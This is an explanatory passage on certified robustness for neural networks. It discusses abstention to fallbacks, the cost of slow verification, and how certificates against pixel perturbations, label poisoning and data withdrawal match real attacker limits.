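When a proof fails, a system that certifies each input as it arrives can abstain and pass the case to a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a slower program. If network B receives 10,000 images a day like those in the test set, the two-second method sends up to 4,000 to the fallback. About 2,500 of these are undecided cases, and the longer analysis suggests that at least 1,800 of those are safe. But that analysis takes ten minutes per image, which may be far too slow for a system in use. A car that must decide at once whether there is an obstacle ahead may not even have time for a human reviewer.

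Lorenz and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can influence training can cause abstentions and shift most of the work to the fallback. A user should therefore know how many cases the fallback can handle and what happens when it receives more.

### Is the threat too narrow?

Critics can fairly object that a real attacker has no reason to keep changes within 0.1 per pixel. Someone who wants a car to misread a road sign can put a sticker on the sign. Certified training may even leave ordinary users worse off, since it often lowers accuracy on unaltered images to protect against an attack that may never happen.

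Lorenz and colleagues explain that new attacks keep breaking defences that rest on testing alone, whereas a sound certificate rules out any successful attack that uses only the changes it covers.

How useful a certificate is depends on how well its perturbation model matches a real limit on the attacker. For pixel changes the match is often poor, and the certificate is mainly evidence of stability near the tested images. The match can be much better for training data. If one worker labelled 50 examples, a certificate against any 50 changed labels covers everything that worker could have done to the labels, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Similarly, if at most 20 people can withdraw their data and each contributed one example, a certificate for up to 20 removals covers every possible combination of withdrawals, provided retraining keeps the remaining examples in their original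 batches.
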